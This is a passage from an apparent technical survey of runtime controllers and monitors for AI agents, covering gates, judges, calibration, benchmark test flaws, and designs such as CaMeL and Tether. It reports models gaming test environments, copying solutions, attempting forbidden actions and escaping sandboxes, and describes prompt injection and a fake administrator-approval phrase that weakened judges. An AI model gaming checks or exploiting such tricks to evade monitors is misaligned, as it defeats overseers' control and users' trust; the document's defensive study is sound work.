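The first assistant reveals nothing, but the second reveals the secret to anyone who knows how it responds. When the company is for sale, both assistants produce the same trace, so examining that trace can't show whether the assistant leaks the secret. That depends on what the assistant would have written if the secret had been different.

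Michael Clarkson and Schneider later named such requirements *hyperproperties*. So far, a policy has meant a set of permitted traces. A hyperproperty is a collection of permitted sets of traces, where each set contains all the runs that some system could produce. Another example, from Ligatti and colleagues, is the requirement that the secret keys a program generates are evenly distributed over all possible keys, which nobody can check from a single key.

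A gate can even cause an information leak. Suppose an assistant proposes meeting at 3 or 4 o'clock at random, so its choice reveals nothing. If a gate blocks "Let's meet at 4" whenever the company is for sale, a message proposing 4 o'clock reveals that the company is not for sale. Schneider notes that ruling out runs can never break a safety property, but it can break a rule about information flow.

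The usual solution is to enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check on a single trace. Schneider's example is a ban on sending any message after reading a file. If the assistant can learn the secret only from that file, and the ban covers every way of communicating, the assistant cannot reveal the secret after reading it. The ban is a safety property, and a two-state automaton can enforce it.

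The gate also blocks harmless actions. If the assistant reads the file and then tries to send 20 messages about lunch and train times, the gate blocks all 20. A narrower definition of "message" would block fewer actions, but the assistant could then leak the secret through an action the definition doesn't cover. For example, an assistant that can still transfer money could signal the secret by choosing whether to send $3 or $4.

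A controller around a language model can also choose what the model reads. If it leaves the secret out of the call that writes the message, the message can't depend on the secret unless something else in the prompt does. A later section describes systems that track where information has gone and can be less strict than a complete ban.

### Deadlines and events outside the gate's control

"Every payment is confirmed within a day" looks easier to enforce than "every payment is eventually confirmed", because 24 hours without a confirmation complete a bad prefix. This makes the rule a safety property if the trace records the passing of time and a run cannot end before the deadline. In their 2003 report, Ligatti and colleagues treat a similar rule, with a limit of ten steps, as a mixture of safety and liveness. A run that ends after eight steps has broken the rule, but could have met the deadline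 by continuing.

Even when the 24-hour deadline for confirming a payment is a safety property, a gate can't enforce it without blocking payments that would have been confirmed in time. The gate can detect that the 24 hours have passed, but it can't stop time from passing or make somebody confirm the payment. Ray's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes the gate can block every action in the trace.

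Schneider shows that the problem disappears if the limit is in steps instead of seconds. Suppose the assistant must confirm a payment before it takes ten other actions. After nine, the gate can block everything except the confirmation. The assistant may never confirm, but then it never takes the tenth action, so it never breaks the rule.

Basin (2012) refines Schneider's account by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Whether the monitor can enforce a rule depends on which kind of action completes a violation.

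| Rule | Event that completes a violation | Can the gate prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| At most $500 a day to one recipient | a transfer | yes |
| No messages after access is revoked | a message | yes |
| No payments after 5 p.m. | a payment | yes |
| Confirmation within 24 hours | the passing of time | no |
| The account is never overdrawn | a transfer or a bank charge | only the transfer |

The first three rules also involve events that the gate can't prevent, such as the start of a new day or the user's decision to revoke access. The gate can still enforce these rules because such events never break them on their own. It only has to keep track of the events and block any proposed action that would break a rule.

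The gate can again enforce a stricter rule for the account. If bank charges never exceed $50, it can block any transfer that would leave less than $50 in the account, though this also blocks some transfers that would have been harmless. For the 24-hour deadline, a controller that can also act could confirm the payment itself shortly before time runs out, if it has the authority. If the recipient has to confirm the payment, the controller can only send a reminder.

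### Checking the rules in advance

A gate examines one run as it happens, which is much easier than predicting everything a program could ever do. *Rice's theorem*, published in 1953, concerns the function a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it produces for each input. If some programs' functions have a property and others' don't, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether its function has that property.

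No checker can always determine whether a program will ever email a competitor. Given any program H that sends no email, we can write a second program that runs H and then emails the competitor. The second program sends that email exactly when H finishes, so a checker that could always predict the email could also determine whether H finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs.

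The theorem covers what programs compute, not how their code is written, so a checker can easily measure a program's length. A checker can also be right about many particular programs. The theorem assumes a programming language that can express every algorithm. A language model that works as a finite automaton can't do that, so the theorem doesn't apply to the model alone, but it does apply to a loop with unlimited memory like the one Schuurmans built around such a model.

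A gate still works despite this. It only has to block the email if the second program tries to send it, which doesn't require predicting whether H will finish.

Ray also asks whether a given rule set can ever block anything. If somebody writes a ban on sending after revocation but misspells the name of the revocation action, the gate will enforce the rule as written and never block a message. An automatic check for such rules would be useful, but whether one can exist depends on the language used to write the rules.

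No program can always determine whether a rule can ever block an action if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and that a rule can test for zero. Ray proves this with Marvin Minsky's two-counter machine, which follows a short list of instructions. Each instruction either adds one to a counter or tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts one if it isn't. This machine can run any algorithm, so no program can always determine whether it will halt. Ray turns the machine into a rule about an action called "tick". Each tick carries out the machine's next instruction, and the rule forbids the tick that would make the machine halt. The rule can therefore block something only if the machine eventually halts. A gate can still enforce the rule easily, since it has to carry out only one instruction per tick.

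Caps and revocations don't need such counters. The total of a day's transfers only goes up, and the rule compares it with a fixed number. Ray proves that an algorithm can always determine whether rules of this kind can block anything. Two simplifications make this possible:

- With a cap of $500 and transfers in whole dollars, all totals above the cap are equivalent. The algorithm needs to consider only the totals from 0 to 500 and a single case for "more than 500", which makes 502 cases.
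- Each recipient has a separate total. If the assistant can exceed the cap at all, it can do so with a single recipient, so the algorithm can ignore the others.

Each day has its own counter, so no total has to be reset, but a trustworthy clock has to date each transfer. A revocation needs only an on/off mark. The problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, though the time can grow much faster. Ray also used a program to test the simplifications on caps of up to three and traces of up to five actions. These tests can catch slips but are not a machine-checked proof.

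The restriction to fixed numbers is essential. The rule "refunds must never exceed payments" uses two totals that only go up, but the difference between them can rise and fall like one of Minsky's counters. A language that can compare two such pairs of totals can again express his machine, so no algorithm can check every rule set written in it.

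## Correctness that depends on meaning or intention

Ray's theorem about gates assumes that every check the gate makes returns the correct answer. A program can add up transfers to determine whether a recipient has already received $500 today. But nobody has written a program that always correctly determines whether an email contains personal data, and the same is true of many of the properties people most want a controller to check. Engineers usually substitute a similar property that a program can decide, but eventually a case arises where one property holds and the other doesn't.

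| Property | Nearest check | Passes the check but is wrong | Fails the check but is fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary is faithful | Every number in it also appears in the source | "Profit rose from $4 million to $9 million", when it fell from 9 to 4 | "Profit fell by $5 million" |
| The request is harmful | It contains a word from a banned list | "Write to my grandmother as her bank and ask for her login code" (no listed word) | "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" |
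| The email has no personal data | No text has the format of a phone or identity number | "The head teacher's wife is back in hospital" | A part number with ten digits |
| A maintainer would accept the code | It passes the project's tests | A fix that copies 200 lines from another file | A correct fix whose new function has an unexpected name |
| The user meant to authorise the payment | The recipient is on an approved list | A payment that a line hidden in an invoice told the assistant to make | A first payment to a new supplier, at the user's request |

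There are only finitely many emails below a given length, so a program could decide whether each one contains personal data by looking it up in a gigantic list of verdicts. The main obstacle, rather than Rice's theorem, is that nobody can fill in such a list correctly, for two separate reasons.

Sometimes the input doesn't contain the information needed for a correct verdict. "Which household chemicals are dangerous to mix?" may come from a parent clearing out a cupboard or from somebody who wants to hurt a flatmate. A program that receives only the question gives both people the same verdict and is wrong about one of them, and a person who saw only the question would do no better.

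In other cases, all the necessary information is available, but nobody has managed to write an exact rule for judging correctness. Whether a summary is faithful depends on the summary and its source. Readers will agree about the profit example, but an exact rule would also have to specify which omissions mislead a reader. A language model can approximate such judgments, so a better judge helps with summaries, but only more information helps with the question about chemicals.

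### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

Programs are much easier to check than summaries, so software is a good place to measure how far a careful check can depart from its purpose. Each issue in the SWE-bench benchmarks comes with tests from the change that originally resolved it. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others should pass before and after, to confirm that nothing else broke. The model sees the issue and the code but not the tests.

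In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It later audited 138 of the 500, choosing problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention.

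One of the faulty problems asks for a change that lets a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The original programmer wrote a new function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The problem description doesn't mention the name, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails before any test of its behaviour runs. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematics library, but the problem description covers only one. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

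The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, which means at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. An audit of problems that a model fails will also mostly find tests that are too strict, because tests that are too lenient show up among the problems a model passes. This audit left out most of the problems that were passed.

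Faulty tests can even reward a model for memorizing details of the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. A model that had not memorized this detail could have written equally good code and failed.

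OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers working separately, five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). This time the faults included tests that were too lenient. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

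OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A forum post, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, describes one person's audit of the whole set and gives a figure of 15% to 24%, counting only tasks the writer considered unsolvable. Some issues that Hu and colleagues' harnesses left unsolved may therefore have had no solution that could pass the tests.

Models must also be passing broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were. Some of these passes may be good solutions that happened to pass an unfair test. Others may be incomplete fixes, or fixes the model didn't work out itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions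 that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised its score by exploiting the test environment instead of solving the task as intended.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers would merge

Even a flawless test checks only what a program does when it runs. The maintainers who decide whether to *merge* a pull request (accept a proposed change into the project) also care whether others can read the code and whether it follows the project's conventions.

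METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simple harness, passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a submission that passed, compared with an average of 1.3 hours per task for the original work. Tests can't cover documentation, for example, because it is free text and there is no output to compare it with.

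In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by five models without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years before, and approved 68% of these. METR divided the models' approval rates by this baseline, so a 34% approval rate became 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score. They would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests.

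Their reasons ranged from style to code that broke something else or did not fix the issue. METR doesn't conclude that models can't write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review, and better instructions would probably remove many of the complaints about quality. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well behind the best, and METR's *Notes* contain no later such comparison. Weak evidence suggested that approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best of their time.

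METR also had to assume that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed submissions for 27 issues and found valid code for only one issue. OpenAI, by contrast, found faulty tests in more than half of the problems it audited. The samples probably explain most of the difference, since OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing, and impossible tests are likely to be more common among those.

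The 68% baseline means that maintainers turned down about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Whether a maintainer would accept a piece of code therefore depends partly on who reviews it and when. Records from public projects are consistent with this. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study of rejected pull requests by coding agents in which only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), an analysis of 8,106 fixes, links unmerged work to failing tests and incomplete fixes, but also to timing and to how a project organises its work.

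Approval doesn't prove that code is right either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that coding agents wrote to make programs faster and that maintainers merged. Of the 30 changes the researchers measured, 18 delivered the intended improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Tests accompanied 28 of the merged changes, but in 17 cases they also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the change achieved anything. A program can easily measure speed, but people had mostly not run that check.

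### Proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proof removes the errors that come from untested inputs, because a proof can cover every input. But a proof checker works on a formal statement, which a person or a model has translated from what somebody wanted.

Suppose somebody wants to prove that F can be reached from A in the six-point graph, and writes the claim as: "There is a list of points that ends in F, and an arrow leads from each point in the list to the next." They forgot to require that the list begin with A, so a list that contains only F satisfies the claim. It ends in F, and since it has no next point, no arrow can be missing. The checker accepts the proof, and would accept the same proof for a graph in which no arrow leads to F.

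The same thing can happen with a rule for a gate. The formal version of the $500 daily cap on transfers to one recipient might forbid only single transfers above $500. An engineer could prove that the gate enforces this rule, and the gate would still let through the transfers of $300, $150 and $100 that together break the cap.

It is not well known how often translations go wrong. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck and report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into the planning language PDDL kept the intended meaning. Most of the translations were valid PDDL, so a syntax checker would have accepted them. Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main claims their lowest rating for certainty. The benchmark shows that the problem exists, but the rate could be quite different for other languages, newer models or statements written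 by experts.

No proof can show that a formal statement matches what its author meant, because the intended meaning is in the author's head. The author can look for mistakes by checking what the statement implies in cases with a known answer. For example, if we delete the arrow from D to F, F becomes unreachable and the claim about A and F should become false. The faulty version stays true, which exposes the mistake. This method tests the statement instead of the program, and like program testing, it finds only the errors that somebody thought to look for.

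### The same action with and without authority

Authorisation is the clearest case of missing information. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in the emails, web pages or files that an agent reads. An assistant's $200 transfer to a builder is the same whether the user asked for it or an attacker planted the request in a forged invoice.

Ray turned this into an experiment with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents in banking, travel, messaging and office work. Ray took the decisive tool call from 123 tasks, 97 that a user wants done and 26 that an attacker wants done, and presented each call twice. In the first version, the instruction to make the call comes from the user and an unrelated text comes from a tool's output. In the second, the two texts change places. The call, its arguments and the wording of both texts are byte-for-byte identical across the versions.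 Under the rule that only the user can grant authority, the call is authorised in the first version but not in the second.

A judge that receives only the call gets the same input for both versions, so it can't tell them apart. Ray gave three small language models both the call and its context, including which text came from the user, and asked each for a risk score. In the last column below, a pair counts as a success if the unauthorised version got the higher score, and as half a success if the scores were equal.

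| Judge's parameters | Unauthorised version scored higher | Equal scores | Unauthorised version scored lower | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 123 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | 56.1% |
| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | 96.7% |

The information is therefore necessary but not sufficient. It had no effect on the smallest model and almost never affected the middle one. The result for the largest is encouraging, but it measures only the order of two scores. A judge that rates the authorised call 40 and the unauthorised one 41 succeeds on this measure, but a gate with a fixed threshold would almost certainly treat the two calls alike.

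The judge also relied on labels marking which text came from the user, and only a controller that has tracked each text's origin can supply them. Even perfect labels show only where a request came from, which is again a substitute for what the user meant. A user who writes "do whatever my accountant's email asks" has given instructions in the email some authority, but probably not enough to justify emptying the user's account.

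### Misses against false blocks

When no check is good enough, the controller asks a judge. A judge typically gives each action a risk score, and the gate blocks every action whose score reaches a threshold. The *miss rate* is the share of violating actions that get through, and the *false-block rate* is the share of compliant actions that the gate stops. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 actions from 0 to 100, and 100 of them are violations. The results might look like this:

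| Block scores of at least | Violations missed (of 100) | Compliant actions blocked (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 9 |
| 50 | 15 | 90 |
| 20 | 5 | 360 |
| 0 | 0 | 900 |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The number of each error also depends on how common violations are. At a threshold of 50, the false-block rate is only 10%, but the gate blocks 85 violations and 90 compliant actions, so just over half of the actions it blocks are compliant.

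The information a gate has about an action limits how low its false-block rate can be at each miss rate. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to identify the rule that reaches this limit. The rule ranks actions by how much more likely the available information is for a violation than for a compliant action, then blocks from the top of the ranking until it reaches the chosen miss rate. No other judge, combination of judges or program around them can do better with the same information.

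In the paired test, this limit means that a gate that receives only the call must block authorised and unauthorised calls at the same rate, because every call is equally likely in both versions. To miss only 5% of the unauthorised calls, it must block 95% of the authorised ones. A controller can get more out of a mediocre judge, for instance by combining it with others, but only up to this limit. To exceed it, the controller has to pass on more information, such as where each text came from.

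Combining judges often reduces missed violations only by increasing false blocks. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of violations and falsely block 10% of compliant actions, and the gate blocks whatever either of them flags. The gate's miss rate can range from zero, if the judges never miss the same violation, to 10%, if they always do. Its false-block rate is between 10% and 20%, depending on how often the judges falsely block the same actions. Iyengar's finding that judges tend to accept the same wrong answers suggests that the reduction in misses will often be smaller than hoped.

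### Small error rates over long runs

An agent may take hundreds of actions in a run, and one missed violation can be enough to do damage. Let q be the share of actions that are violations, b the judge's miss rate and H the number of steps. A given step contains a missed violation with probability qb and is free of one with probability 1 − qb. If the steps are independent, the chance that a run contains at least one miss is

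1 − (1 − qb)^H

If 10% of actions are violations and the judge misses 5% of them, qb is 0.005. The chance of at least one miss is about 5% in a run of 10 steps, 39% in a run of 100 and over 99% in a run of 1,000. To reduce the chance to 5% in a run of 100 steps, the judge could miss only about one violation in 195, roughly a tenth of its original miss rate.

False blocks compound in the same way. If the judge also stops 5% of compliant actions, 99% of the 100-step runs contain at least one false block. A gate that seems accurate on single actions can therefore interrupt nearly all long tasks and still let a violation through in more than a third of them.

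The estimated share of runs with a miss depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. In this example, there is on average half a missed violation per run, however the misses are distributed. If the judge has a blind spot that makes it miss every violation in 5% of runs and none in the rest, only about 5% of runs contain a miss, but each of those contains about ten. If no run contains more than one miss, half of all runs have one. The formula also assumes that blocking an action doesn't change what the agent tries next, which is often false for a live agent.

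### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A company could choose its threshold by trying the judge on known violations. *Conformal calibration* does this with a guarantee that holds for any judge. To miss at most 5% of violations, the company has the judge score n known violations and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is 0.05 × (n + 1) rounded down. With 39 violations, k is 2, so the gate blocks everything that scores at least as high as the second-lowest violation.

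If the next violation is of the same kind as the 39 known ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if its score falls below the threshold, in one of the two lowest places, so the chance of a miss is at most 2 in 40, or 5%. This guarantee holds even with a poor judge, but a poor judge causes more false blocks than a good one.

Ray applied this method to 23 judges, ranging from small open models and a dedicated safety classifier to commercial models. The judges scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, made up of the 97 user tasks, which counted as compliant, and 35 attackers' goals, which counted as violations. Depending on the judge, a randomly chosen violation scored higher than a randomly chosen user task between 66% and 86% of the time. With a target miss rate of 5%, the calibrated threshold blocked everything for all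 23 judges.

This result follows from the small number of examples, not the quality of the judges. Ray repeatedly split the data in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, which left 17 or 18 violations for calibration. Five per cent of one more than that number is less than one, so k rounds down to zero and the method blocks everything as a precaution. It needs at least 19 violations to do anything else. Ray acknowledges that a perfect judge would have had the same result.

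The results at a 10% target are more informative about the judges. Here k is 1, so the threshold is the score of the least suspicious violation in the calibration half, and one attacker's goal that looks harmless is enough to lower it. At this target, Gemma 2 9B, one of the better judges, missed about 1% of violations and falsely blocked 78% of the user tasks (95% confidence interval 66% to 90%). At a 20% target it missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the data don't confirm that it met the target.

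This poor performance is probably due in part to what the judges were shown, which was only the instructions, without the conversation, the tool calls or any sign of who had written them. An instruction to send money may read the same from a user and an attacker, so no judge could have separated all of these cases. On a different set of 60 tool calls, which Ray selected and labelled, a 7-billion-parameter judge with a 10% target missed 6% of violations and falsely blocked only 3% of compliant calls. A 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58%, and one with 0.5 billion blocked everything. The amount of false blocking that comes with a guarantee therefore varies widely with the judge and with what it sees. Both sets are small and the study is a single-author preprint, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

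Long runs make calibration much more demanding. To keep the chance of any miss in a 100-step run below 5%, Ray's simplest method divides that 5% by the number of steps, which leaves 0.05% per step. By the same arithmetic as before, this requires at least 1,999 known violations, and with fewer the gate has to block everything. Treating each complete run as one example avoids the division, so 19 recorded runs can be enough, provided that future runs resemble them as a whole.

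Both methods are vulnerable because they rely on this resemblance, and an attacker can choose violations that differ from the known ones. Ray added a 16-token phrase to the text the judges saw, which claimed prior approval from an administrator but didn't change what the instruction asked for. At a fixed threshold of 50 out of 100, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this test. Ray proves that a gate calibrated on ordinary violations can still offer a guarantee under attack if the largest possible increase in the miss rate is added to the original target once for every step. With an increase of 20 points and an original target of 5%, the sum passes 100% at the fifth step, and the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

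## Controllers as safeguards for agents that act

A gate can correctly allow or block every action it checks and still fail to protect a resource, because the agent may have another way to reach it. Computer security addresses this problem with a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to a 1972 report by James Anderson and applies it to agents that type commands into a computer.

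### Four conditions for a protective gate

A reference monitor has to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for somebody to verify. For an agent's gate, this comes to four conditions:

- Every action that could do the harm in question passes through the gate.
- The agent cannot change the gate or its rules.
- The gate gets its information from a source that neither the agent nor an outsider can falsify.
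- The written rule matches what its author wanted.

For example, the gate can't enforce the $500 daily cap on transfers to one recipient if the assistant can also pay through the bank's website, if it can edit the file that contains the cap, or if the gate reads the day's total from notes that the assistant keeps. The gate also fails if the written rule forbids only single transfers above $500.

Meeting these conditions always means trusting some other component. Sistla and colleagues assume an adversary who controls every command the agent issues and knows all the rules, but they still have to trust the core of the operating system, the software that traces running programs, the network proxy and their own code for interpreting the traces. A fault in any of these could let the agent bypass the gate. Such faults are a practical concern. In 2026, agents under test reached outside systems from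 environments meant to isolate them, as Fortune reported in August.

### Checks that read the database

A simple gate suits airline customer service because many of the rules concern facts in a database. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses a benchmark whose tools carry out any well-formed request. The cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even when the airline's policy forbids this. The policy is in the agent's prompt, but nothing enforces it. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any error message.

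Reddy and colleagues put four short programs, none of which calls a language model, between the agent and the tools. When the agent asks to cancel a reservation, one program looks up the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. If the policy allows the cancellation, the call goes through unchanged. Otherwise the program blocks the call and sends the agent the reason. The other programs check baggage changes, block changes to the number of passengers, and stop the agent from changing a record it hasn't read.

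The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repetition with 750 new runs. Most of the gain came from the 26 of 50 tasks in which a check blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The share of tasks that the agent solved on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

Blocking can raise the success rate here because the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. An unauthorised cancellation makes the task fail at once, so blocking it gives the agent a chance to do something else. Part of the gain may also come from the rejection message, which gives the agent information. Reddy and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

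They also audited each check, including a fifth that they left out of the main experiment. A block counts as correct if the benchmark's reference solution doesn't make the blocked change. The last column shows how the success rate changed, in points, when they removed that check from the set of five.

| Check | Blocks | Correct blocks | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | −2 |
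| Reading before writing | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Basic economy fares (left out) | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | +4 |

The cancellation check's perfect score means that it never blocked a legitimate cancellation in these runs. The score doesn't measure whether the check caught every forbidden cancellation or whether the agent then finished its task. In one task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five times. The baggage check is just as deterministic, but it was wrong 40 times out of 42.

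Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation check accounts for almost all of the gain. The removal test supports this only weakly, since removing the check lowered success by 2 points, while the four checks together had raised it by 12. Removing the passenger check raised success even though all nine of its blocks were correct, which suggests that differences of this size may be due to chance.

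The benefit of the checks depends on the tools not already enforcing the policy. In a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools refuse forbidden requests, the checks didn't improve results (37 successes in 64 runs, against 40 without the checks), partly because one check contained an error. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, still attempted forbidden changes, and the checks raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. That experiment was small, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

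The study's design has two other limits. Reddy and colleagues used the same tasks to write the checks and to test them, and they didn't try the control that Wang and Huang used for their harness, which was to state the rules more forcefully in the prompt. Better prompting would probably not have helped in one task, where the user lies about the facts to get a cancellation. The agent solved it in all 16 attempts with the checks and in at most one of 16 without them, because the cancellation check relies on the database instead of the user's account. This is an example of the third condition. The first condition is met less fully, since the gate lets a call through whenever a check crashes.

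### Rules about order, enforced during generation

Many policies concern the order of actions, such as "identify the customer before opening an order". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a controller for such rules. A developer writes the rules in a small formal language with terms like "before", "after" and "exists". The rule for opening an order requires that an earlier lookup of the customer by email succeeded, that the order exists, and that it belongs to the customer found.

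Agent-C keeps a trace of every tool call, with its inputs, its output and the relevant state of the tools. While the model writes its next call, the controller does the following:

1. It parses the unfinished text into a proposed call.
2. It looks up any facts the rules refer to, such as the owner of the order.
3. It translates the rules, the trace and the proposed call into a logical formula, and a solver determines whether the formula can be true.
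4. If the call would break a rule, the controller has the model write another version and lowers the chance of repeating the same violation.
5. It continues until the call complies or the limit on retries is reached.

This combines a gate with something close to a mask. With an open model, the controller can go back to a single argument or function name and have the model rewrite only that part. Commercial services don't provide the probabilities of all tokens, so the controller has to request the whole call again.

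With Agent-C, conformance to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The controller refuses any action that does not satisfy the rules as written, so a lower score would have revealed a fault in the program. The rate of tasks completed in compliance with the policy rose less, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, which still failed more than a quarter of its tasks.

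A weaker model, Qwen3-32B, gained more, rising from 25.5% to 53.3% on the retail tasks. With DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, its score fell to 9.6%.

One of the printed rules shows why the fourth condition is difficult. The shop's policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues translate this as requiring that either the payment method matches the order's record or its name contains "gift_card". They call the translation faithful, but it doesn't require the gift card to exist or to belong to the customer. Unless the refund tool or another rule checks this, a run could score 100% and still break the policy.

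The overhead of such systems is poorly documented. Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems and found a measured delay in milliseconds for only one. They also give their lowest certainty rating to the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance, because the claim rests on two studies in narrow domains.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

A payment can satisfy every rule about order and eligibility even if the request came from a forged invoice. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, deals with this by separating the user's request from the data the agent reads. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts the values the program needs from emails or web pages. An invoice can then supply an amount, but it cannot add a payment that the program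 doesn't contain.

The value itself may still be false, so CaMeL records where each value came from. A rule can then block, for example, payments to an account number that appears only in an email. The design works well when the steps of a request are known in advance, but poorly for a request like "do whatever my accountant's email asks", where the steps are in the email.

**Tether follows information through arbitrary commands.** CaMeL's program consists of tool calls with known effects. A coding agent can run any script, and nobody can reliably predict from the text of a script which files it will open. Sistla and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, therefore let each command run and watch what it does:

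1. The command runs on a disposable layer over the file system, so its changes don't yet affect the real files. A proxy holds any outgoing network request.
2. The controller records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into a few abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
3. A policy engine compares these actions with the rules.
4. If the rules permit them all, the controller makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them. It decides about each network request before letting it out.

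Ray's theorem about gates assumes that nobody can undo an action. Tether makes file changes briefly reversible, much as an edit automaton holds back a payment. A network request can't be undone, so Tether must allow or block it before the command finishes.

The rules use labels. Each file has a confidentiality label, from Public to Secret, and an integrity label, Trusted or Untrusted. When a command copies data, the label goes with it. In the main example, a company's inventory is Sensitive and a status report is Public:

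| Command | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory into the report | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

The two uploads use the same command, so a gate that examined each command by itself would have to treat them alike. If the agent first copies the inventory to other files, every copy carries the label too.

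The agent's context window also has a label, which rises to match whatever the model reads. Copying a file with a command doesn't show its contents to the model, so the label doesn't change. This makes Tether less strict than Schneider's ban on all messages after reading a file. Once the model has read the inventory, the sample policy works much like that ban and allows uploads only to approved addresses, because any later upload might contain what the model read.

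### What the proofs and perfect scores cover

The policy that Sistla and colleagues tested has 24 rules. They proved seven guarantees about it in Lean, a language whose proofs a small program can check. Two of these are that Secret data never enters the model's context window if it wasn't there at the start, and that Secret data never leaves the local machines. The proofs hold for permitted runs of any length, but they concern the abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues could only test whether Tether translates a real command into the right abstract actions.

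They generated many small workflows with a known flow of data, ran each one with randomly chosen commands, and compared the resulting labels with the correct ones. They also had a language model try to get around the gate in ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether as they fixed the faults its attempts exposed. This result applies only to a simple artificial environment and to the kinds of actions Tether can trace.

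The main experiment replayed recorded runs of agents from two benchmarks of system administration and software work. Some runs contained only an ordinary task, and others also contained a harmful one. It compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands. In one version, that model also received Tether's rules and labels as text.

| Controller | Harmful runs blocked (of 344) | Ordinary runs blocked (of 1,590) |
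|---|---|---|
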